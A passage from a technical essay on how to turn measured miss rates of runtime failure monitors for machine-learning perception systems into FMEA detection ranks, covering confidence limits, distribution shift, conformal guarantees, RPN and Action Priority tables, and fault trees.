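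### Weighting failures by severity

Instead of separating the modes, a team could keep one number and give severe failures more weight. The generalized risk of Traub and colleagues allows this, because it accepts any measure of error and not just right or wrong. For the pedestrian monitor, the weighted miss rate would be

(weight × 30 + 18) / (weight × 100 + 900).

| Weight of a severe failure | Weighted miss rate | Rank |
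|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 6 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 7 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 9 |
| 100 | 27.7% | 10 |

The monitor is the same in every row, so the rank depends on the weight. A weighted miss rate also counts severity twice, because the worksheet already has a severity column.

Moderate failures can still hide how well a monitor detects severe ones in the weighted miss rate. With a weight of 10, a monitor that misses 25 severe and 80 moderate failures has a weighted miss rate of 17.4%. The original monitor has a better rate, 16.7%, even though it misses five more severe failures.

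*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested how much such weights matter for models that answer questions about medical images. It sorted the questions into three levels of potential harm, then calculated the share a model could answer with at most 20% of its accepted answers wrong, weighting both the share and the error rate by harm. Compared with equal weights, weights of 1, 3 and 9 roughly halved this share on one dataset and raised it slightly on another. Yet the ranking of the confidence scores hardly changed, so a benchmark that reports only which score is best would not reveal the loss of about half the apparently safe work on the first dataset.

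Using weights in training is no more reliable. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, training with cost weights lowered the cost-weighted error at every coverage on a synthetic dataset but raised it at every coverage on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. When Lechuga López and colleagues gave rare conditions more weight in training, the models assigned higher probabilities of those conditions to patients who had them, but rejecting uncertain cases seldom became significantly more useful.

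The same problem can arise inside a monitor's score. In the database system, a judge model detected 58 of the planted wrong aggregates, but 11 of those answers still reached the user because the score averaged the judge's finding with other checks, whose good results outweighed it. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that extracts text and tables from documents, avoids this by lowering a page's maximum score with each serious error, however much of the rest is correct. But its policy requires a reduction of only ten points for a critical error, such as a wrong value in a form, so a page with such an error could still score 90 out of 100. For an alarm, a stricter rule is safer, where one sign of a severe failure triggers it.

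Severity weights are useful for choosing a threshold, where a team has to compare harms of different kinds, but they do not belong in the detection column.

### From an aircraft hazard to a required recall

Pai works in the other direction, from the hazard to the metric. The system detects No Entry signs as part of a proposed emergency braking system for aircraft. The hazard is that an aircraft taxis into a closed area or onto a road. The pilots are the main protection, and the system only warns them if they are distracted, so the safety analysis classes the loss or malfunction of the warning as minor. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The analysis divides this allowance among the parts of the system, and the share for unconfirmed signs is 2 in 10,000 per sign.

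The time available then limits how many images the system can use. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. At top taxi speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres before the pilot brakes and another 20 metres while stopping. If the system has to detect a sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. To analyse the 12 images in its detection window in that time, the system would need about ten images per second.

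The 6-of-12 rule tolerates six misses, so if the network misses a sign in a share *p* of images and the misses are independent,

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 12 images. This is how Pai arrives at the limit of 12.4% and the stricter requirement of 10%, which means a recall of at least 90%. If the hazard were more serious and the allowance 100 times smaller, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%.

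This method's strength is that the recall applies to one failure mode with a known consequence. A network that recognised many kinds of airport sign could not meet the requirement for one kind by doing well on the others. A team could derive the required recall for overlooked pedestrians in the same way, starting from the share of them that is allowed to go unhandled.

An average can hide poor detection even within a single failure mode, however. Suppose 10% of No Entry signs are worn or badly lit, and the network misses them in 55% of images, while it misses the other signs in only 5% of images. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the network meets the requirement. But the system would fail to confirm about 53% of the worn or badly lit signs, or 5.3% of all signs, which is more than 260 times the allowance. The test on real image sequences that Pai requires would expose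 the problem only if it included enough worn and badly lit signs.

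## How many recorded failures does a rank need behind it?

The pedestrian monitor missed 48 of 1,000 failures, a miss rate of 4.8%, which is just under the 5% maximum for rank 6. Another 1,000 failures from the same roads would give a slightly different count. A monitor whose true miss rate is just over 5% should be ranked 7, but it would still miss 48 or fewer in about 42% of such tests. A team that converts the measured rate directly into a rank can easily choose one that is too good. It should instead convert an upper confidence limit, usually the 95% limit, which falls below the true miss rate in at most 5% of tests.

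### From a count to a limit

A perfect score is the simplest case. If a monitor misses a share *m* of failures and the misses are independent, it catches all of *n* failures with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. A perfect score supports a limit of *m* at 95% confidence if this probability is no more than 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*).

For a limit of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 failures. For small limits, *n* is roughly 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses the same formula to work out how much data an object detector needs. The last column of the table assumes that one frame in 200 contains a severe failure, as in the invented example.

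| Limit on the miss rate | Rank | Failures needed, all caught | Test frames needed for severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 59 | 11,800 |
| 2% | 5 | 149 | 29,800 |
| 1% | 4 | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 598 | 119,600 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1,497 | 299,400 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | About 6 million |

Detecting all 100 severe failures would give an upper limit on the miss rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 3.0%, which would support only a rank of 6. Any miss raises the number of failures needed. For a limit of 1%, one miss raises it from 299 to 473. A monitor is also harder to rate when its network fails less often, because it takes more frames to collect the same number of failures.

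If the monitor misses *k* of *n* failures, the exact limit is the miss rate *p* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, for *i* from 0 to *k*.

The solution is a quantile of the beta distribution, which Gogulapati also uses to calculate limits on selective risk. The spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*). For the pooled failures, BETA.INV(0.95, 49, 952) gives 6.1%.

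| Failures | Missed | Measured miss rate | Rank | 95% upper limit | Rank from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 of 1,000 | 4.8% | 6 | 6.1% | 7 |
| Moderate | 18 of 900 | 2% | 5 | 3.0% | 6 |
| Severe | 30 of 100 | 30% | 10 | 38.4% | 10 |

With 1,000 recorded failures, the monitor could miss no more than 38 and still support a rank of 6. If it kept missing 4.8%, the team would need about 32,000 failures to bring the limit down to 5%, so improving the monitor may well take less work than collecting more data. Using the limit worsens the rank most when the test is small. The FAME monitor, which detected 29 of 31 silent failures, has a limit of 18.9%, so its rank of 7 becomes a 9.

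A worksheet with several such rows needs even more data. If ten rows each have a 95% limit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one limit is too low can be as high as 40%. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error by the number of results that a safety argument relies on. With ten rows, this raises the number of failures needed for each row from 299 to 528.

The rank should come from the upper limit, because choosing too good a rank is more dangerous than choosing too poor a one. FMEA teams normally enter their best estimate, so a row ranked from the limit may look worse than a row that nobody has measured, which can make comparing the two unfair. The worksheet can record the measured rate and the count next to the rank.

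### What weakens the count

The formulas assume independent failures. Suppose the 100 severe failures come from 20 hazards of five frames each, and the monitor catches them all. The upper limit on the miss rate is 3.0% if the team counts frames but 13.9% if it counts hazards, so the rank changes from 6 to 8.

Patel and Jung's results on real recordings depended heavily on whether they counted frames as independent. They combined several networks that find cars in laser scans, and rejected detections on which the networks' outputs were too uncertain. They chose the rejection threshold under one condition, then tested whether it kept the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones within a limit under another. Of 240 results, 168 were conclusive when they treated every frame as independent, but only five were when they treated each continuous recording as one unit. The validation set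 of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, about half the 299 needed for a limit of 1%. Even 150 may overstate the number of independent units, since some recordings come from the same drive and share its weather.

Variants of the same test case are also related. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran their robots on hundreds of variants of ten basic tasks. When they accounted for the similarity between variants of a task, the confidence interval for one monitor's cost more than doubled in width.

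Corrupting images is a common way to produce more failures. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) obtains 45,000 test cases from 1,000 photographs by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at three strengths. It estimates uncertainty by resampling whole photographs, because the 45 versions of one photograph are not separate evidence. A team that counts failures should likewise group them by photograph.

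A harder problem is that results for one kind of corruption may not apply to another. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) tests a method that adjusts an object detector's threshold to the image quality. On images with glass blur, the threshold was off by an average of 0.011 when the method's training included glass blur and 0.110 when it didn't. Leaving random noise out of training made little difference to the error on noisy images. Failures that engineers invent can also be easier to detect than real ones, as the planted errors in the database system were. Adding more artificial failures narrows the confidence interval around the miss rate, but that rate may still be wrong for real driving.

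Wrong labels can distort the count in either direction. If the network is right but the label is wrong, the frame counts as a failure, and as a missed one if the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose that 12 of the 48 missed failures in the invented example are label errors like this. The corrected count is 36 of 988, the limit falls to 4.8%, and the rank returns to 6. Reviewing missed failures by hand is therefore worthwhile. But reviewing only those biases the count, because some real failures may be among the frames counted as correct, for example where the network, the monitor and the labeller all missed a pedestrian in dark clothing.

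Patel and Jung had doubts about their own labels. At one threshold, their system accepted 1,536 detections that were counted as wrong and lay in the camera's view but matched no labelled object. They did not measure how many of these were real, unlabelled objects.

A team that uses test failures to pick its threshold cannot also treat them as an independent test. Gogulapati used separate images to list candidate thresholds, choose among them and test the result. He chose among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so he divided the permitted 5% chance of error by 315. For one threshold, 15 of 846 accepted images were wrong. The correction raised the upper limit on that error rate to 4.0%, from the 2.7% that would apply to a threshold fixed in advance. For a miss rate, the same correction for choosing the best of 20 thresholds would raise the number of failures needed from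 299 to 597.

Patel and Jung test candidate thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest to the most permissive, and keep the last one that passes before the first failure. This avoids dividing the error among the candidates. For an alarm threshold, the team would start with the setting that raises the most alarms. Alternatively, the team can set the threshold first and then collect new failures for the rating.

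### The same threshold in other conditions

Even a large test with good labels supports a rank only for conditions like those in the test. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set an object detector's confidence threshold on images from clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of road users and other objects. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. New thresholds for night images brought the figure back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image. A monitor with a fixed threshold faces the same risk, although this experiment tested a detector rather than a monitor.

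Patel and Jung provide more direct evidence, because their uncertainty threshold acts as a monitor. A threshold chosen on nuScenes accepted about 8% of the wrong detections there, which gives a rank of 7. On KITTI, another driving dataset, the same threshold accepted about 25%, a rank of 10. The monitor separated right from wrong detections better on KITTI, with an AUROC of 0.905 compared with 0.749 on nuScenes, but all its uncertainty scores were lower there, so more errors stayed below the threshold. A separate network was trained for each dataset, so either retraining a network or driving somewhere new could change the rank.

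The results for rain show why a team should look at the miss rate itself. With a threshold chosen in clear weather, the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17% in rain, although the threshold rejected nearly the same shares of correct and wrong detections as before. The average rose because the network made more errors and because they were spread differently over the frames. Most of this change belongs in the occurrence rating, and the detection rating could stay about the same.

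False alarm rates can change just as much. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of a monitor that reads a robot model's internal activations so that it raised false alarms on 5% of successful runs. On tasks held back for testing, the false alarm rate averaged 26.5%. The simpler progress monitor's rate was 7.25%, but its test runs came from tasks that were also in the data used to set the threshold, so the two rates are not directly comparable. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector of manipulated images on images with random noise that did not change the classifier's answers. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on clean images gave 4.8% under weak noise and 17.5% under strong noise.

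A new threshold can correct scores that have all moved up or down, but it cannot help when the monitor no longer ranks failures above successes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, a monitor for real robot arms had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained for. Its AUROC fell to 0.536, close to chance, after the robot switched to another task and a differently trained model.

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues found that the AURC of the simplest confidence score rose from 0.0056 to 0.093 when they corrupted a set of small images. AURC includes the classifier's errors, so the increase doesn't show how much worse detection became.

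### What statistical guarantees cover

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps an average error rate within an allowance. Taylor and colleagues use it for the share of objects a detector misses. If each recorded failure counts as one case, it can also set a monitor's alarm threshold. The team picks the highest threshold for which

*n* / (*n* + 1) × measured miss rate + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ allowed miss rate.

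The extra term counts the next failure as a miss. For the pedestrian monitor, the left side is 49 / 1,001 = 4.9%, so the developers' threshold would meet an allowance of 5%, although the 95% upper limit is 6.1%. The results differ because conformal risk control keeps the miss rate within 5% only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of test failures. With 1,000 failures, it would allow up to 49 misses, and a threshold chosen that way has a true miss rate above 5% almost half the time. This may suit a company that calibrates many monitors, but a guarantee about the average is too weak for a rank, which describes one monitor.

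Patel and Jung use the Learn then Test method, which gives the stronger kind of guarantee. The threshold it selects keeps the error rate within its limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee requires more data or leads to more alarms.

Neither method assumes a particular score distribution, but both require the test cases and future cases to come from the same conditions. The same applies to robot monitors calibrated on successful runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers only measurements for unfamiliar conditions.

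Taylor and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each kind of weather. With one threshold for all conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, more than the 20% allowed. With separate thresholds, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition in that dataset. But choosing the right threshold requires identifying the current weather, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions.

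Another approach gives more weight to test cases that are more common on the road than in the test. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses this weighting to extend the guarantee to changed conditions, but assumes that the correct weights are known. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets out two conditions for such a guarantee. The same input must be equally likely to produce an error in the test and in the field, and no input may be more than a fixed number of times as common in the field as in the test. Weighting therefore cannot make up for a test that contains no snow. When the data cannot support the guarantee, the method provides no guarantee, and an FMEA team should then keep the rank for a network without a monitor.

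### Revising a rank from field data

Alarms from cars in use are easy to collect, but they show only the failures that the monitor caught. To estimate the miss rate, the team also has to check frames without an alarm. Suppose the cars record 20,000 new frames with the same rates as in the invented example. Reviewers label all 2,092 frames with an alarm and a random tenth of the others. They find the 952 detected failures and, in the sample, about five silent ones, so they estimate 50 silent failures in total and a miss rate of 5.0%.

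Five is a small count, however, and its 95% upper limit is 10.5. There may be as many as 105 silent failures, which gives a limit of 105 / (952 + 105) = 9.9% and a rank of 7. Labelling all 20,000 frames would take about five times as much work and give the same rank. A random sample would find too few rare severe failures, so the team would need another way to find them, such as a second sensor or later frames in which the pedestrian becomes visible.

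Unlabelled recordings cannot replace this work. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that they can reveal a change in the inputs, but that certifying a threshold for the new conditions requires labelled examples from those conditions unless further assumptions are made about the change. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that, without labels, nobody can tell whether the scores of a monitor for unfamiliar inputs have changed because familiar inputs look different or because more unfamiliar ones are arriving.

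It can also be unclear which conditions the field data should include. Engineers interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* did not know how to measure data variety or how much data should come from darkness, rain or snow. A team can at least list the conditions in which the car may drive and count independent hazards in each.

Patel and Jung sort the results for a new condition into three groups, depending on whether the data show that the limit holds, show that it does not, or are inconclusive. The same approach works for a rank. Suppose a team has given a failure mode a 6, which allows a miss rate of up to 5%, and then collects 60 independent failures of that mode in rain, without regard to whether they raised an alarm. If the monitor caught them all, the data support the 6 in rain with 95% confidence. If it missed seven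 or more, the data show with the same confidence that its miss rate in rain is above 5%, and the team has to assign a worse rank. If it missed one to six, the result is inconclusive, and the team should treat the 6 as unverified in rain and use the rank that matches the upper confidence limit on the miss rate until it has more data.

Field data can also improve a rank. If the monitor caught all of 100 independent failures before release and all of another 199 in the field, the combined 299 support a rank of 4 instead of 6. The team can combine the counts only if the network, monitor and threshold have stayed the same and the field failures come from conditions the rank is meant to cover. After an update to the network, the team has to start counting from zero.

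A team that recalculates an ordinary 95% limit every week will eventually get a misleading result by chance. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses a test that stays valid however often someone checks the result. The test monitors the miss rate of a document retrieval system. In simulations where the miss rate stayed exactly at the allowance, it raised a false alarm in 2.1% of runs, within its budget of 5%. When conditions worsened after a model update, it raised an alarm in more than 92% of runs. According to the same paper, a threshold that keeps adjusting itself can hide a harmful change, because the system's own output may not reveal it. A car with such a threshold should record every adjustment, because the test failures are no longer evidence for a threshold that has moved far from its tested value.

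## What does the rating change once it is in the worksheet?

An FMEA team uses its severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) ranks to decide which failure modes to work on first. In the older method, the team multiplies them into a risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D, which runs from 1 to 1,000. In the car industry's newer method, the team looks up the three ranks in a table. With either method, a much better monitor may barely change a row's priority.

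### Multiplying ranks

The ranks on Huq and colleagues' scale are unevenly spaced, so the RPN does not fall in proportion to the number of missed failures. The table shows the effect of changing only D.

| Change in D | Change in miss rate | Missed failures fall by | RPN falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.2% to 0.01% | 95% | 50% |
| 4 to 3 | 1% to 0.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 7 to 6 | 10% to 5% | 50% | 14% |
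| 8 to 7 | 15% to 10% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 10 to 9 | 100% to 20% | 80% | 10% |

Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 cuts missed failures by a factor of 20 but only halves the RPN. In the last row, a team adds a monitor to a network that had none. The monitor catches four out of five failures, and the RPN falls by a tenth.

A small change in the miss rate can affect the RPN more than a large one. The pedestrian monitor misses 18 of 900 moderate failures, exactly 2%, so the measured rate gives a D of 5. One more miss would lower recall only from 98.0% to 97.9%, but would raise D to 6 and increase the RPN by 20%. Another 26 misses after that would change neither D nor the RPN.

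The RPN can also put two rows in the wrong order. Suppose two failure modes are equally severe. One has an O of 5 and a D of 5, so on the radiotherapy scale up to 0.2% × 2% = 0.004% of treatments have an undetected failure. The other has an O of 3 and a D of 8, or up to 0.05% × 15% = 0.0075%. The second mode allows almost twice as many undetected failures, but its O × D is 24, against 25 for the first. Huq and colleagues' description of the RPN as rising with the probability of an undetected failure holds when only one rank changes, but not always between rows. On a roughly logarithmic scale, adding ranks comes closer to multiplying probabilities, and the sums here, 10 and 11, put the rows in the right order.

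Critics object to multiplying the ranks. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the ranks are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distance between one rank and the next, so their product has no clear meaning. They also report earlier objections by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and some of them, such as 60 and 120, can each come from 24 different combinations of ranks. A one-point change in a rank can also have very different effects on the RPN. Ranks of 3, 8 and 8 for S, O and D give an RPN of 192, as do ranks of 8, 3 and 8, but raising S by one point adds 64 to the first RPN and 24 to the second.

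Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, adds that better detection can greatly lower the RPN without reducing the hazard. This criticism is fair for a warning light that nobody acts on, but weaker for a monitor that triggers a timely response, because the response can prevent the harm. It is a good reason to rate detection and response together, as the monitoring rating does.

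In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) offer a more limited defence of the RPN. They accept most of the criticism and cite a study in which experienced assessors' RPNs varied by a factor of ten, but they still use the RPN to compare ways of checking proton therapy plans. Experts scored 44 failure modes without any check and then with each of three checks. The total RPN fell by 40.3% with checks of the machine's log files, 34.7% with physical measurements and 8.5% with an independent dose calculation. Emert and colleagues consider such comparisons justified if the experts apply the same scoring rules throughout and draw conclusions from the overall pattern rather than from single rows.

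A comparison of the pedestrian network with and without its monitor could follow the same rules. But the RPN for severe failures would not change, because D is 10 both with no monitor and with one that catches 70% of them. A team that has measured miss rates can compare those directly, without the RPN. The method of Emert and colleagues is more useful for rows with no data.

They also warn that teams can confuse O with D, because "in time" is open to interpretation. Suppose a tracker keeps following a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect for two frames. One team may say no failure occurred and lower O, while another may say the system handled the failure and lower D. Either choice is defensible, but a team that lowers both counts the tracker's benefit twice.

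### Action Priority

In their joint handbook, AIAG and VDA replaced the RPN with the Action Priority (AP), a table that assigns each combination of S, O and D a high, medium or low priority. These levels rank the need for action, not the risk. According to VDA QMC, the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are adequate when the priority is high, should do so when it is medium, and may do so when it is low.

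The 2018 draft gave high priority to every failure with an S of 9 or 10 and an O of 6 to 10, whatever its D. The published table kept this rule. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, and Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022), in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*, both reproduce it. For an S of 9 or 10, the priorities are:

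| O | D of 1 | D of 2–4 | D of 5–6 | D of 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Other parts of the draft did change. A failure with an S of 7 or 8, an O of 4 or 5 and a D of 5 or 6 had high priority in the draft but has medium in the published table. The two reproductions also disagree about one entry. For an S of 7 or 8, an O of 6 or 7 and a D of 1, Barsalou gives high priority and Panyukov and colleagues give medium, so a team with such a row should check the handbook.

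The detection rating (D) has little influence on the priority overall. For more than half of the 100 combinations of severity (S) and occurrence (O), the priority is the same at every D. Panyukov and colleagues converted the priorities to numbers and estimated that D counts about half as much as O and a quarter as much as S.

The main argument for this design is that the RPN can be the same for a life-threatening failure and a barely noticeable one. In Barsalou's example, both failures have an O of 6, but the first has a D of 2 and the second a D of 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the AP is high for the first and low for the second. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations in which every rank was equally common. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a commonly suggested threshold for action, while 3,199 had a high AP. The AP table can therefore reduce the number of compulsory actions,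 though real worksheets do not contain every rank equally often.

VDA QMC's draft for systems that monitor themselves gives high priority to a failure with an S of 10 and a frequency of at least 5, even if the monitoring rating is 1 or 2. According to the draft, good monitoring satisfies the safety requirements in this case, but drivers still get warnings and have to make unplanned visits to the workshop. Similarly, if a pedestrian detection network often fails, a perfect monitor would make the car safe but would keep interrupting the journey.

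Panyukov and colleagues object that when S and O are high, a team can hardly change the priority by improving detection alone. If the pedestrian monitor's miss rate for severe failures fell from 30% to 0.1%, the AP would still be high, even though there would be 300 times fewer silent failures. A team that looks only at the AP has no incentive to improve the monitor this way. The objection is less serious than it sounds, because the team can leave a high-priority row unchanged if it documents why its controls are adequate, and a low measured miss rate is good evidence for that. It is also reasonable to push the team to improve the network itself when failures are severe. But the AP is of little use for choosing between monitors.

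### The completed worksheet

The ranks below are part of the invented example. S follows VDA QMC's draft, which gives a 10 to effects on the safety of pedestrians or passengers. The wrong positions get a 5, on the assumption that they only make the ride less comfortable. O applies Huq and colleagues' frequency limits to the share of frames, and D applies their detection limits to the upper confidence limit. Every alarm triggers hard braking, without filtering. A pooled row covers all the network's failures for comparison.

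| | Overlooked pedestrian (severe) | Wrong position (moderate) | Needless emergency stop | Pooled row for all network failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5% |
| Threshold | Developers' threshold, 6% false alarms | Same | Same | Same |
| Measured miss rate | 30 of 100 (30%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | Not measured | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| 95% upper limit | 38.4% | 3.0% | None, 100% assumed | 6.1% |
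| S | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| O | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| RPN | 700 | 270 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Evidence | Stored frames, counted as independent; timing and response untested | Same | False alarms counted on stored frames; no test of anything that could cancel the braking | Same as for the two failure modes it combines |

Two of the occurrence ranks are borderline. Huq and colleagues set rank 6 at less than 0.5%, so overlooked pedestrians get a 7. The pooled failures, at exactly 5%, fall between ranks 9 and 10, so they get the more cautious 10.

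The AP table has its own scales, so the borrowed detection ranks do not belong in it. The difference in scales does not affect the AP for overlooked pedestrians and needless stops as long as O is also at least 6 on the handbook's scale, because the AP is then high at every D. For wrong positions with an O of 8 or more, the AP would be high if D is 5 or above and medium if D is lower, so the team would need an official detection rank.

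The monitor's own false alarms have the highest RPN in the worksheet. This is a useful warning, because a car that brakes hard about 2,000 times an hour is unusable.

The pooled row has the same RPN as the row for overlooked pedestrians by coincidence. A team might read its ranks as a very frequent failure that the monitor detects moderately well, and so try to reduce the number of failures overall. If retraining removes 700 of the 900 position errors, as in the earlier example, the pooled O falls to 8, the pooled D rises to 8, and the RPN falls from 700 to 640. The network still overlooks as many pedestrians in the car's path, and the monitor still misses 30 of them. In the separate rows, the RPN for overlooked pedestrians correctly stays at 700.

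Separate rows do not solve every problem, because the detection scale ends at a miss rate of 20%. With 100 severe failures, the upper limit would support a D of 9 only if the monitor missed no more than 13. The team could therefore more than halve the number of silent severe failures but lower the RPN only from 700 to 630.

The same limit can also reward a change for the worse. Suppose the developers raise the threshold until only 1% of correct frames cause a false alarm. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, as in the earlier calculations, the monitor misses about 60% of severe failures and 10% of moderate ones.

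| | RPN at 6% false alarms | RPN at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked pedestrian | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong position | 270 | 360 |
| Needless emergency stop | 1,000 | 700 |
| Total | 1,970 | 1,760 |

The total RPN falls by about a tenth, while the number of pedestrians overlooked without an alarm doubles. A team that compares designs by total RPN would choose the higher threshold. Every row of the worksheet should include the measured miss rates, because they would reveal this mistake.

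### Detection ranks in published analyses

Published FMEAs of machine learning systems offer little guidance on using measured miss rates. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* uses the scale of Huq and colleagues, but its ranks are the judgements described earlier. The row for a model that lacks robustness has a D of 10 and an RPN of 240, twice the next highest. The analysts explain that physicians review the model's output before deciding on treatment, so a second round of the analysis could lower D.

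How far it could fall depends on how often physicians notice the model's errors. The analysts gave a D of 2 to a separate row, in which a faulty model output leads physicians to misinterpret a patient's data. On their scale, this means that about 1 in 500 such errors goes undetected. That would be impressive for human reviewers, and the paper includes no measurement to support it. However, the analysts describe the example as generic and warn against using its values in a real FMEA. A hospital could obtain a real value by giving physicians cases with known model errors and counting how many they catch.

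Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt FMEA to AI agents that process documents in several steps. They assess risk by severity, probability and exposure, which replaces detection and describes how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. But in their experiment they sorted the monitors' findings by severity alone, because estimating the other two factors would have required data from real use.

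The experiment used an early version of an auditing system with known defects. Its monitors produced 10,453 findings over 220 runs, and the severity rules sent 243 of them to people for investigation. The simulator counted hidden system files as missing documents, which caused 220 of those 243 findings.

Leaving out detection makes sense for sorting findings, since a monitor has already detected something in each case. But the method cannot account for failures that produce no finding. Boston and colleagues planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents, and the monitors' findings looked the same with and without the errors because the system's larger defects hid any sign of them. In an ordinary FMEA, each type of planted error would get a D of 10. The severity of the findings does not reflect this, so a team that adopts the method would still need a separate test for silent failures.

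Schmitt and colleagues keep detection as a factor, but their criteria rate development processes, not a monitor in operation.

Judgement can also fail before anyone chooses a rank, when a team leaves a failure mode off the worksheet. A measured miss rate does not correct that omission. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' FMEAs of antibiotic treatment with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Nine of the incidents were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The teams' occurrence ranks also bore little relation to how often staff reported each type of incident, although staff do not report every error.

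### Keeping the measured probability

A fault tree avoids much of the distortion because it works with probabilities. It starts with a harmful outcome and traces it back to its causes, which are joined by "or" gates, where any one cause is enough, or "and" gates, where all of them must occur together. Huq and colleagues explain that a check often creates an "and" gate, because an error gets through only if the check fails too.

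In the invented example, a pedestrian goes unnoticed if the network overlooks the pedestrian *and* the monitor raises no alarm. If every alarm leads to a successful response, the probability per frame is

0.5% × 30% = 0.15%.

If driving resembles the test data, then at 36,000 frames an hour this means 54 frames an hour with an overlooked pedestrian in the car's path and no alarm. Nobody could work out this rate from an RPN of 700. The rate also falls in proportion to the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor missed 13% of severe failures instead of 30%, there would be about 23 such frames an hour.

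The team can also combine probabilities, but there is no rule for combining two detection ranks of 10. Suppose the team adds a second monitor that also misses 30% of severe failures. If the two monitors' misses are independent, 9% of severe failures get past both, but if they miss the same failures, 30% still do. The team can measure the joint miss rate and put it in the fault tree.

A diagnostic analysis such as FMEDA does the same calculation with rates. In the example, the network produces 180 severe failures an hour, and a diagnostic coverage of 70% leaves 54 of them undetected.

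Krisper recommends replacing ordinal ranks with a quantitative approach, in which a team estimates a range for each factor, simulates many combinations and compares the resulting losses with what the organisation is prepared to accept. Unlike a single rank, a range shows the uncertainty in the severe miss rate, whose 90% confidence interval of about 22% to 38% corresponds to roughly 40 to 69 silent frames an hour if the network's failure rate is exactly 0.5%.

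Ranks still have practical advantages. Most rows in an FMEA have no measured probabilities, and a fault tree that combines one measurement with ten guesses may look more precise than it is. Customers may also require an FMEA. Krisper acknowledges that quantitative methods can also overlook an important factor.

For a monitored network, the team should treat the measured miss rate as the main result and the rank as a label derived from it. The miss rate and its confidence limit go into the fault tree and the written justification for any high-priority row. The rank goes into the D column, next to the count it came from. If a customer later requires a different scale, the team can look up a new rank without repeating the test.
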